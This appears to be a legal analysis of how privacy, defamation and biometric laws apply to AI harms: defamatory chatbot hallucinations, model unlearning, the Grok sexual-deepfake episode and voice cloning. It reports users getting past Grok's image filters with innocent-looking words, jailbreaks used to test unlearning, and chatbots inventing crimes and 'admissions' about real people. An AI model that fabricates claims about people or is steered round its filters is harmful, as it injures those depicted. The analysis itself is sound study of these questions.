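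The case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT called a child murderer, is much closer to Marian's. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports that the false story included a 21-year prison sentence. noyb (2025) complained to the Norwegian authority on 20 March 2025, relying on Article 5(1)(d). It wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model to eliminate inaccurate results. Ireland's authority took over this case too, and was still handling it in October 2026.

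By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT had begun searching the web and no longer called Holmen a murderer. According to Dawn (2025), noyb argued that the false information still remained in the system. That claim is hard to interpret because the model never memorized the statement. Its weights contain a tendency of unknown strength to produce such stories about Holmen, and web search makes that tendency less likely to show. An authority could test for it by switching off web search and asking about him many times. If the model regularly repeated the murder story, noyb would have good grounds for demanding a change to the model, but if it invented something different each time, an order to delete that story would accomplish little.

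OpenAI might also dispute that the GDPR covers every hallucination. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Per Meyerdierks and Marek Steffen Jansen, 2026) argues that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. If a user asks for a crime story with Marian as the villain, a reader has no reason to treat the plot as information about her. But her landlord asked who she was and received her real profession and town along with the conviction. Holmen's story likewise included his full name and details resembling his life.

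### Removing data or hiding it

Unlike a blocklist, unlearning is supposed to produce a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The developer divides the training data into a forget set, which might contain the charity run's page, and a retain set with everything else. Retraining from scratch on the retain set removes the page's influence completely, but would be far too expensive to do for every request.

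However, developers replace their models regularly. OpenAI says it filters blocked details out of future training runs, so Marian's number should not enter the next model if the filter catches every copy. Deletion would then be complete once the old model is no longer in use, which may never happen if its weights are public.

Staufer also surveys methods that change an existing model, which takes less compute. A developer can train the model further with a penalty for reproducing the data to be forgotten, or train a second model to imitate the first on everything except that data. It can also look for the weights that contribute most to a particular fact and alter them. None of these methods guarantees that the information is gone.

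Asking the altered model for Marian's number is a poor test, because a model that has learned to refuse gives no number either. Researchers therefore try to recover the information with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, or with relearning, which is brief further training of the altered model. If Marian's number returns after training on text that did not contain it, the unlearning only hid it. In his 2025 survey of this research, Staufer reports that attackers can often recover sensitive information in these ways, and that it is difficult to confirm that anything is gone because the knowledge in a model is entangled.

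Hiding the number may still be enough when a company keeps the model on its own servers, because outsiders can attempt jailbreaks but cannot retrain the model to relearn the number. Under the EDPB's likelihood test, the same unlearning method might therefore be enough for a hosted model but not for one that anyone can download.

The Canadian regulators had asked OpenAI to undo its models' training on information it had collected without consent, or to show why it could not. OpenAI replied that its models store no copies of their training data, and that undoing the training was not currently feasible because each adjustment of the weights depends on all the earlier ones and nothing records which data caused which change. This explains why OpenAI cannot find Marian's number in the weights, but it does not show that the number is absent, since a trace that nobody can isolate may still affect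 the answers.

Unlearning also requires the developer to know what information to remove from the model. Staufer designed WikiMem partly to find this out. But no training document contains the invented conviction, so the developer has nothing to put in the forget set. The developer could only train the model to answer differently, for instance by responding that it has no information about any convictions. OpenAI already attempts this kind of fine-tuning.

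### What a defamation claimant has to prove

American claimants have mostly sued for defamation over false chatbot statements. State laws differ, but the five elements that Adams sets out for Delaware are typical. The statement must be defamatory and refer to the claimant, and the defendant must have communicated it to a third party (called "publication"). The third party must have understood that it was defamatory, and the claimant must have suffered injury. For some kinds of statement, the claimant need not prove a specific financial loss.

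The claimant must usually also prove fault. A public figure must show "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Private individuals generally need to show only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, brought what appears to have been the first defamation suit over a chatbot's output. When a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit, it replied that the suit accused Walters of embezzling money from the Second Amendment Foundation. Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age* explains that Walters had nothing to do with that lawsuit. On 19 May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) attributes the ruling to OpenAI's warnings about inaccurate answers and to Riehl's admission that he had not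 believed the claim.

The judge also found no fault. According to Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, Walters could not prove even negligence, because OpenAI led the industry in reducing hallucinations and warned its users about them. The law professor Eric Goldman considers the case too weak to settle much. But in his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), he points out that if such warnings defeat liability, lawsuits like this have no future.

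Two later suits against Google have got further, at least at the stage where a judge decides whether a complaint may proceed. Starbuck sued over 22 statements that came after he had repeatedly warned Google, publicly and through its legal department, starting in December 2023. Google argued that he had not identified who received them. In July 2026 Judge Adams held that he had alleged enough, because two people had approached him about things they had read. She stressed how little Delaware requires at this stage, and Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion that an AI output can be defamatory.

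Starbuck also relied on the chatbot's own statements. It supposedly told him that it had given 2,843,917 users false information about him and that Google had deliberately built in a bias against people like him. Google replied that Starbuck could hardly trust these "admissions" when his whole complaint was about the tool's falsehoods. As a matter of evidence, that objection seems right to me, because a model generates an account of its maker's motives the same way it generates an invented crime. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Adams thought it premature to rule the idea out before the parties had exchanged evidence.

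James Keene's suit concerns a false claim similar to the one about Marian's conviction. Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, says that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, stated that he was serving life without parole. One summary cited Wikipedia, though Keene says Wikipedia contained no such claim. In September 2026, a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed and treated whether a disclaimer was present as a disputed fact. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that Keene filed a new complaint in October, alleging that false summaries continued for more than a year after he first notified Google and that Google had privately apologised. If he is right, an AI tool connected to a search engine can still get a person's criminal record badly wrong, which weakens the case for using web search to correct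 such errors.

In these suits, Keene seeks at least $250 million in general damages, although another part of his complaint mentions $2.5 million, and Starbuck seeks $15 million from Google. As of autumn 2025, no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*. Meta had settled a similar claim by Starbuck that August and hired him as an adviser on political bias in its chatbot.

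### Marian's conviction under both laws

In Cork, Marian could complain to the Irish authority without proving that anyone believed the chatbot or that its developer was careless. She would need to show that the statement was about her and false, and the developer would have to defend the steps it took to keep its data accurate. The authority could order a correction and impose a fine, but the fine would not go to her. She could claim compensation in court under Article 82 of the GDPR if she proved that the violation had caused her damage. noyb's experience suggests that a decision could take years, and the landlord would have let the flat to somebody else long before then.

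In Chicago, she would have a better defamation claim than Walters had. Her landlord believed the statement and turned her down because of it, so she can identify a reader and a loss. As a private individual, she would probably have to prove only negligence. The disclaimer would be the developer's best defence, and the Georgia ruling suggests that a court might also accept ordinary industry precautions as reasonable care.

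Timing would also count against Marian. Keene and Starbuck both argue that Google continued after they complained, whereas she learned of the conviction only after the landlord had read it. A correction request would not undo that first loss, but if the chatbot then repeated the claim to another landlord, her lawyer could argue that the developer had been told about the problem and failed to act.

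A recent German case shows that an injunction is another possible remedy. The Munich Regional Court temporarily prohibited Google from spreading false claims in its AI Overviews that linked two publishers to scams, and held the company directly responsible for them, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). The claimants were companies, which the GDPR does not protect. Google is contesting the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026). If other European courts follow it and extend the same protection to individuals, someone like Marian could get an order against the false statement while a data protection complaint is still pending. Google would then have to comply, and might well use the same kind of filters that OpenAI described to the Canadian regulators.

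## Sexual deepfakes and who answers for them

A correction does little for Marian once a patient has seen a sexual picture of her. She needs someone to block the picture before anyone sees it or take it down quickly. Responsibility might lie with the stranger who made it, the company behind the image tool or the forum that showed it. With Grok, the same corporate group owned both the tool and the platform. Regulators in several countries have decided, or are still deciding, how much of the blame the group can pass on to its users.

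### The edit button

xAI develops Grok, and its sister company X Corp. runs the social network X. People could make images with Grok in a chat inside X, on a separate app and website, or by tagging the @Grok account in a public thread. The first two kept the result private unless the user shared a link. The @Grok account posted it in the thread.

The fullest account of what happened is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.'s and X.AI LLC's compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). From about April 2025, users could ask @Grok to edit images, and in July xAI introduced Grok Imagine, a model that preserved people's faces better. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures other people had posted. According to the companies, some users then got around the filters with innocent-looking words such as "paint"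 and "floss".

X Corp. and xAI say they learned on 28 December that people were using Grok to make sexual images of others without consent. X Corp. started its crisis protocol, and the @Grok account posted an apology for a picture of two girls, apparently aged between 12 and 16, in sexualised clothing. On 8 January 2026, xAI blocked such requests to @Grok and restricted image generation there to paying X subscribers. It extended the block to the Grok chat inside X and the separate Grok app on 14 January. The Canadian commissioner opened complaints against both companies the next day and published his findings on 11 June.

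Nobody knows exactly how many sexualised images Grok made. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated about 3 million between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. News reports put the total at 1.8 million over roughly the same period, or more than 6,000 an hour. Another nonprofit, AI Forensics, examined over 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January. Just over half showed people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger. According to Computer Weekly, 81% of the people in minimal clothing presented as women.

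The companies reported much less. By 6 March, X Corp. had removed 126 posts after complaints from users in Canada, and xAI said it could not reliably count such images on its separate app. The commissioner took no position on the total.

The Center's count begins the day after the companies say they learned of the problem. If the count is roughly right, Grok produced an average of about 270,000 sexualised images a day while its operators knew about the problem.

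### The Canadian reasoning

The commissioner first held that a false picture can be personal information. He reasoned that a deepfake appears to be about a particular person, even if software generated the body.

The commissioner then found that sexualised deepfakes require express consent because they are sensitive, fall outside people's expectations and carry a real risk of significant harm. Someone who posts a holiday photo or a professional portrait does not expect a stranger to turn it into a sexual image, and the person pictured may not be the one who posted it. The possible harms include blackmail and the loss of a job.

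X Corp. and xAI replied that they did not need anyone's consent. Each argued that the user who writes a prompt decides on the collection, use and disclosure of the information and so bears the main responsibility. They also described users' purposes as "personal" and "artistic", both of which PIPEDA exempts.

The commissioner rejected this because the companies built the tool, host it and make money from it. According to their privacy policies, they also collect prompts, uploaded pictures and posts to provide their services. He therefore held them accountable for what the tool produces, even though a user supplies the photograph and the idea.

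This argument is strong for a company that runs the service on its own computers. It would be weaker for a developer that publishes a model's weights, because the developer never receives Marian's portrait if the stranger runs the model at home.

Finally, the commissioner applied PIPEDA's separate test of whether a reasonable person would consider the purpose appropriate. He weighed the sensitivity of the information, the companies' business need, whether they had a less intrusive option at a comparable cost, and whether the benefits justified the loss of privacy. He accepted that offering an image generator is a legitimate business aim, but not when it allows sexual deepfakes of people who have not consented. The less intrusive option was the same tool with strong safeguards from the start.

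The companies had assessed the privacy risks in advance, but badly. X Corp. assessed an earlier image model in Grok but did not add Grok Imagine to the assessment until March 2026. xAI noted in its assessment that people might use Grok to make realistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. It rated even the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes as a low risk, partly because it limited how many requests people could make without logging in. It did not consider that large numbers of users might make such images, and it did not assess @Grok separately because the account involved no new data processing. The commissioner thought it should have, since @Grok published its images to everyone who could see the thread.

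The Grok assessments show that a company's own risk assessment does little good if no outsider checks it before launch.

### Consent from people the company cannot ask

To get Marian's consent, xAI would have to know that she is the woman in the portrait and how to reach her. The stranger who uploads the picture will not tell xAI this, and if xAI adds a checkbox to confirm that she has agreed, he can tick it anyway. xAI could instead require a live selfie from the person in the picture and compare the faces, but it would then be measuring the faces of people who have never used Grok, which raises questions under biometric law. No form of consent could make the tool acceptable for sexual images of children.

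The commissioner admitted that checking consent may be impractical for a social network or a freely available chatbot, but said the companies had created this difficulty through their own choices and could not use it as an excuse. In practice, his consent rule therefore prohibits a type of image. His recommendations were mainly about safeguards, and none told the companies to set up a consent procedure.

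That is a sensible result, but the appropriate-purpose test would have led to it without the consent rule. The consent rule is also awkward for harmless edits. If someone uses Grok to remove a passer-by from a wedding photo, the company processes the passer-by's image, and PIPEDA in principle requires some kind of consent for that too. The commissioner did not have to resolve this because he limited the investigation to sexualised deepfakes.

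The appropriate-purpose test has its own weakness. The commissioner framed the question around a service "capable of" producing sexualised deepfakes, but almost any good image model can produce them if someone tries hard enough. He wanted the companies to show that their safeguards were sufficient, but did not specify an acceptable failure rate. If users made a million abusive requests a day, a filter that stopped 99.9% of them would still let 1,000 through.

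### What X and xAI accepted and refused

The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend Grok Imagine on all their products until they could show that the safeguards worked. They refused, arguing that their new measures made a suspension unnecessary. xAI said it had improved its detection of requests to remove clothing and of images of minors. It had also limited what people could generate without paying.

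The companies disputed his conclusions but agreed to his other recommendations:

- a formal process, within six months, for finding and reducing privacy risks in new products;
- an annual audit of the safeguards by an independent third party, until the problem is fully resolved;
- evidence that they regularly look for sexualised deepfakes that have got past the safeguards;
- progress reports on clearer warnings and better ways to report images.

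They also promised quarterly reports with statistics. The audit is probably the most valuable commitment, because OpenAI did not agree to a comparable outside test of its training-data filter.

X Corp. told the commissioner that its early measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, but did not say how many there had been. xAI gave no figures for the separate app. The commissioner therefore declared the complaint well-founded and unresolved, though he cannot order a suspension or impose a fine. One day after he published his findings, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that had found explicit AI-made images still on Grok's platform.

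### Private users under the GDPR

In Europe, the stranger could make an argument similar to the one X and xAI made for their users. He could rely on the GDPR's household exemption, which recital 18 limits to activity with no connection to a profession or business. The Court of Justice has interpreted the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), decided under the directive that preceded the GDPR, a Swedish church volunteer wrote about her colleagues on a website. The Court held that making information available to an indefinite number of people is not a purely personal activity.

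The man who made Marian's deepfake would therefore be exempt from the GDPR while the picture stayed on his phone, but not after he posted it on an open forum. If he had sent it only to a few friends, it would be less clear whether he was exempt. Even where the GDPR applies to him, Marian has to find out who he is before she can use it.

The exemption does not protect the company behind the tool. Under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that give private individuals the means to process data. European authorities can therefore answer part of the defence the companies raised in Canada, but they must still show that the company is a controller of the photographs people upload.

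### *Russmedia* and the duties of platforms

The Court of Justice dealt with a platform's responsibility in *Russmedia*, decided on 2 December 2025. The case did not involve AI. In 2018, an unknown person placed an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian classified-ads website. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it less than an hour after she complained, but other websites had already copied it.

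The Court held that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, jointly with whoever had placed it. The company published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and its terms gave it wide rights to reuse them. Before publication, such a marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and check whether the advertiser is the person shown. If the advertiser is someone else, the marketplace must refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser can prove that the person explicitly consented or that another exception applies. It must also take security measures against copying. EU law generally protects hosting companies from liability for user content they do not know is illegal, but the Court held that Russmedia could not use that protection to avoid its duties under the GDPR.

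The ruling helps Marian because the Court treated the false claim about the woman's sex life as sensitive data. A sexual deepfake would probably count too, so European law would require explicit consent much as Canadian law does. If the forum is also a controller, it may have had a duty to stop the picture before anyone saw it.

It is unclear whether the ruling applies to forums and social networks. A marketplace can make advertisers wait while it checks their identity, but a social network that did this for every sensitive post would work very differently. The Court's Advocate General had advised against requiring checks before publication. The @Grok account may be an easier case. The companies' own software created the image and posted it under an account that xAI operated, so it is hard to describe the companies as merely hosting something a user provided.

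### Inquiries in Ireland, Britain and Brussels

X's European company is in Dublin, so Ireland leads the GDPR case. The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced on 17 February that it had opened an inquiry into the @Grok images. It is examining whether X had a lawful basis, built data protection into the design and carried out the required impact assessment. The inquiry appears to still be open.

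The UK's privacy regulator, the ICO (2026), had announced formal investigations of X and xAI on 3 February, and these too appear to be unfinished. The law firm Macfarlanes' *X marks the spot* called the ICO's route arguably more straightforward than the parallel investigation by Ofcom, the communications regulator, which enforces the Online Safety Act.

That Act limits what Ofcom can investigate. It covers services where users can encounter each other's content, search services and providers of pornography. Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction on the day the ICO announced its investigations, according to a timeline by Digital Policy Alert. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom could not investigate the separate Grok service for creating illegal images. Data protection law applies even to a one-to-one exchange with a chatbot,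 as long as the company processes personal data.

Ofcom's case against X has also moved slowly. Ofcom opened the investigation on 12 January and narrowed it on 14 October to X's duties concerning illegal content, and by then it had not issued a provisional finding (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). It could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of the company's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

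The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The investigation was still unresolved on 3 December, according to Vergnolle (2026) in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. She found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item", much as xAI had rated sexualised deepfakes in its privacy assessment. The Digital Services Act can cover an AI tool that is part of a platform, but not a separate "nudify" app (Tech Policy Press, *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*).

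One victim, a British MP named Jess Asato who had criticised Grok, sued xAI in the High Court in June 2026 for misuse of private information and breach of data protection law. She wants damages and an order for "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). To block images of her alone, xAI would have to recognise her in any photograph a user uploads, which probably means storing measurements of her face. Blocking sexual edits of all real people would avoid this and protect more women.

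### Italy's order against Clothoff

Italy's Garante acted faster against a much smaller company. On 1 October 2025, it ordered the operator of Clothoff, an app that generates nude pictures from ordinary photographs, to immediately stop processing Italian users' data while it investigated. The Garante objected that the app could not check whether the person in a photograph had consented and did not mark the results as fake.

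The Garante could act alone because the operator was based in the British Virgin Islands. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority under the one-stop-shop, so each national authority can open its own case. With X, the other European authorities generally have to leave the main decision to Ireland, although they can take temporary measures in urgent cases. But the Garante has little power over an offshore company that ignores it, and other apps can replace one that withdraws from Italy.

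In December 2025, the Garante warned users of services such as Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff that making and sharing such content from real people's images or voices can violate data protection law as well as criminal law. Italy has also had a specific offence since October 2025. Anyone who causes unjust harm by spreading a convincing AI-made image, video or voice recording of a person without their consent can face one to five years in prison. The content need not be sexual, so the offence could cover the fraudster's imitation of Marian's voice if playing it to her father counts as spreading it.

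### The American removal duty

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent. This includes a "digital forgery" that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real picture. For forgeries of adults, prosecutors must also prove that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the picture shows a minor.

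Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties, but victims can't sue a platform under the Act. Civil liberties groups objected that the short deadline and weak protection against false requests would lead platforms to delete lawful pictures.

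If Marian lived in Chicago, the Act would probably be the quickest way to get the picture off the forum. She would not have to prove who made it or whether the forum is a controller. But the 48 hours begin only when she makes a request, and by then a patient has already seen the picture. The removal duty does not require safeguards from the company whose tool made the picture, and the duty was not yet in force during the Grok affair.

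### The European ban on nudification tools

Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the EU's new rules, told Euronews (2026) that there was a perceived "lacuna" in existing law concerning deepfakes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds a prohibition to the AI Act. The prohibition has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or sound showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material.

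A company may not put such a system on the market if making this material is its intended purpose. The same applies to a general image tool if two conditions are met:

1. The system's design or functions make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical changes.
2. The company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that result and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

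This is more precise than the Canadian test of whether a service is "capable of" producing sexualised deepfakes. An image model does not become illegal because an expert could retrain it to make nude pictures. The regulation's recitals say safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, but they give no percentage. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

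The regulation also handles consent more sensibly. A company that sells a tool for making intimate images must have a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown. The provider of a general tool such as Grok can instead block such images, and so does not have to identify and contact everyone in users' photographs.

But the stranger may escape this ban, because the only users it covers are "deployers" who use a system for the purpose of making such images, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI in a personal, non-professional activity. Prosecutors would then need another law. SCL's *ICO announces investigation into Grok* (2026) notes that creating such an image or asking for one has been illegal in the United Kingdom since 6 February 2026. EU countries have until June 2027 to make it a crime to produce sexual deepfakes and then make them public,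 if doing so is likely to cause serious harm.

A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. The Commission enforces the ban for AI systems built into very large platforms, and it is supposed to look first at the risk reports those platforms file under the Digital Services Act. X did not assess Grok in its reports. The Commission can investigate further, and it will have to if platforms keep leaving their own AI tools out.

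Vergnolle doubts that adding provisions is better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, says legislators rushed the new prohibitions and notes that companies can still export AI systems banned within the EU. Vergnolle has a point about Grok, since the Commission already had powers over X. Her argument is weaker for a standalone nudification app, to which the Digital Services Act does not apply.

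### Which law applies to whom

The American and European laws also leave out many of the images that Grok made. The removal duty applies only to intimate images, which generally means nudity or sexual acts, and the EU regulation expressly excludes partial nudity if no intimate parts are visible. Neither law usually covers a photograph edited to put a woman in a bikini. AI Forensics counted people in minimal clothing, which includes such pictures, so neither its figures nor the estimates of "sexualised" images show how many would be illegal under these laws. Data protection law can cover the bikini picture because it only requires the picture to be about an identifiable person.

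| Law | Person who makes the image | Company behind the tool | Platform | Speed so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIPEDA | Not for purely personal purposes | Yes, if it handles the data commercially | Yes, if it handles the data commercially | Findings on Grok after five months |
| GDPR | Once he publishes the image | Yes, if it is a controller | Marketplaces, and possibly social networks | Immediate order against Clothoff; Grok inquiry opened in February 2026 |
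| UK Online Safety Act | No | Only for services within the Act's scope | Yes | Grok case open since January 2026 |
| Digital Services Act | No | Only if the tool is part of a covered service | Yes | Grok case open since January 2026 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Once he publishes the image | No | Yes | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request |
| EU nudification ban | Probably not, if he acts privately | Yes | Only for AI tools it provides or uses | In application since 2 December 2026 |

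In Cork, Marian should ask the forum to erase the picture and report the man to the police. She could also complain to the Irish authority about the company behind the tool. If the man had instead run an open-weight model on his own computer, no company would have handled her portrait. The EU ban could still apply to whoever released the model without adequate safeguards. Under the regulation, which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the system was released.

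## Biometric consent laws and cloned faces and voices

A fraudster cloned Marian's voice from half a minute of her podcast and phoned her father. If she lived in Chicago, she could sue the voice-cloning service under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) without proving a financial loss, but only if the service had turned the recording into what the statute calls a voiceprint.

### What the laws count as biometric

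BIPA's definition of biometric identifiers covers fingerprints, voiceprints, retina or iris scans, and scans of hand or face geometry, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10*. The law also covers "biometric information", meaning information based on an identifier and used to identify someone. It does not define "voiceprint", and it expressly excludes photographs. Marian's portrait is therefore not covered, but measurements that software takes from it may be, and courts have let people sue over face templates made from ordinary photos.

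A Texas law has a similar list. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and violations carry penalties of up to $25,000 each. Since January 2026, the law has exempted the use of biometric identifiers to develop or offer AI systems, unless somebody uses the system to identify a specific individual.

Under Article 4(14) of the GDPR, personal data are biometric if they result from specific technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and "allow or confirm the unique identification" of that person. The stricter rules of Article 9 apply only if the data are also processed to identify someone.

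| Law | What it covers | Role of identification | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPA | Voiceprints, scans of face geometry and a few others | Courts generally require that the data could identify someone | The person concerned |
| Texas | Voiceprints, records of face geometry and a few others | AI development is exempt unless the system is used to identify someone | The attorney general |
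| GDPR, Article 4(14) | Results of technical processing of bodily or behavioural traits | The data must allow or confirm identification | Authorities and the person concerned |
| GDPR, Article 9 | The same data | Identification must be the purpose | Authorities and the person concerned |

All these rules were written with systems that recognise people in mind, but a cloning service can copy a voice without knowing whose it is.

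### How software copies a voice

Many voice-cloning systems begin with an encoder, a network that turns a recording into a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers called a speaker embedding. Training teaches the encoder to produce similar lists for recordings of the same person and different lists for different people, regardless of what they say. A speech generator then uses the embedding to turn text into speech in a matching voice.

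Systems that recognise callers use the same kind of list. To check whether two recordings come from one person, software can compare their embeddings **a** and **b** by calculating

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

and accept a match above a chosen threshold. The overlap is more than a resemblance. In 2018, Ye Jia and colleagues at Google built a cloning system around an encoder that they had trained to verify speakers. That is good evidence for calling a speaker embedding a voiceprint, since a company could take the numbers out of the cloning system and use them to recognise Marian.

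Other systems have no separate encoder. They treat the clip as the beginning of a recording and generate a continuation in the same voice. Information about the speaker is then spread across temporary calculations, and the company may store only the clip, perhaps in compressed form. The company could argue that no voiceprint ever existed. Two services could therefore produce the same fake phone call but have different legal duties because of their internal design.

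An embedding also can't identify anyone until it is compared with something. Suppose a system wrongly matches 1% of other speakers. If a caller claims to be Marian, a match with her stored embedding is useful evidence, but searching for her among a million voices would return about 10,000 wrong people. The same embedding can therefore confirm who she is yet be almost useless for finding her. The GDPR's definition of biometric data expressly includes confirming identity, whereas American courts have had to work out from BIPA's short text what an identifier must be able to do.

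### *Zellmer* and *Delgado*

Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photos of him. To suggest names for the faces in a photo, Facebook cropped and straightened each face and converted it into a string of numbers called a face signature. It compared the signature with templates of the uploader's friends who had switched on face recognition, then deleted the signature.

The federal appeals court for the western states ruled on Zellmer's BIPA suit in June 2024. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Judge Nelson (2024) rejected the lower court's view that BIPA could not protect strangers whom Facebook had no practical way of asking for consent. The statute applies to any "person", whether or not they are a customer. That part of the ruling would help Marian, who has no account with the cloning service.

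Zellmer still lost, because Nelson held that an identifier must be able to identify someone and found no real dispute that face signatures could not identify people who did not use Facebook. The signatures could predict age and gender, but that only narrows down who a person might be, and Zellmer himself had been wrongly matched to a woman.

The outcome depended heavily on this evidence. Facebook could identify its users from face signatures because it had their templates. It had no template for Zellmer, so he stayed anonymous, but another company with a labelled photo of him might have been able to identify him. Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, adds that this court is not the leading authority on an Illinois statute. He expected BIPA litigation to slow down a lot if other courts followed the ruling.

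Natalie Delgado's case against Meta, over voice messages sent through Facebook and Messenger, has gone better for the claimant so far. Meta argued that a voiceprint is "something more" than a recording and that Delgado had to show Meta had used one. Courthouse News reported that Judge Susan Illston disagreed in 2024, ruling that it was enough to allege that collecting the data made Meta capable of determining users' identities. Illston has not found that Meta collected a voiceprint, but according to MLex's *Meta may be capable of identifying people based on voice recordings* (2026), she refused in May 2026 to decide the case for Meta without a trial, because the parties dispute whether Meta could identify Delgado from her recordings.

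Meta won a voiceprint suit under California law, but the judge found that the user had authorised the use of his voice data (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). Marian has authorised nothing, so a cloning service could not use that defence against her.

A voice-cloning service would have a better defence if it computed an embedding, produced the fake speech and deleted the embedding without ever knowing whose voice it was, which is close to *Zellmer*. A service that saves voices under people's names looks more like the company Illston described.

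### Faces in training data

Claimants have struggled to get courts to decide whether training an image model involves a scan of face geometry. The best-known suits concerned Lensa, a Prisma Labs app that turns selfies into drawn portraits. According to Biometric Update's *Pindrop exempted from biometric data privacy lawsuit*, some Lensa customers sued in 2023, alleging that the company used their face data both to edit photos and to train its network. A judge sent that dispute to arbitration.

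Tyrone Brantley sued on behalf of people whose pictures were in LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images used as training data. He had never uploaded any pictures to it himself. On 6 August 2024 a judge in Illinois dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction and of standing, which requires a sufficient personal injury, according to Inside Class Actions' *Judge Makes Class Action Claims Against Magic Avatar AI App Disappear* (2024). The court did not rule on the question about face geometry.

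A biometric claim is easier to state when the measurements are already on record. IBM had published a research dataset that attached facial measurements to photographs, and in December 2024 a federal judge in California let Illinois residents pursue a reduced BIPA claim against Google over it (Konnath, *Google Must Face Trimmed BIPA Suit Over IBM Dataset*, 2024). Without such a record, claimants have to explain how the software works. *Northwestern University Defeats Biometric Suit Over Event Photos* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a judge dismissed a suit over a photo-sharing service at the university because the claimant had not adequately alleged that it collected biometric identifiers.

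BIPA fits Clearview AI far better than any image generator because Clearview's whole product was identification. The company scraped billions of photographs from the web, measured the faces and sold police forces a service that finds other pictures of the same person. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview agreed not to sell access to its face database to most private companies in the United States. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a separate class settlement, which gave class members a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $51.75 million, because Clearview could not afford a large payment.

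Attorneys general from more than 20 states objected to that arrangement, partly because it did not require Clearview to change what it does. The arrangement also gives people whose face data Clearview took a financial interest in the company's success. So even where a biometric law plainly applies, suing for money may leave the database in use.

### Voices in training data

Most of the new cases are against voice developers. By late May 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of BIPA Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026) showed at least a dozen BIPA suits against AI companies, including several by musicians and three against Fireflies.AI, which makes software that takes meeting notes.

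Seven Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators have sued nine companies under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) over the alleged use of voiceprints to train AI. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* names the defendants as Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, ElevenLabs, Adobe and Samsung. In October, Yelovets's *When a voice becomes data* still described the allegations as unproven.

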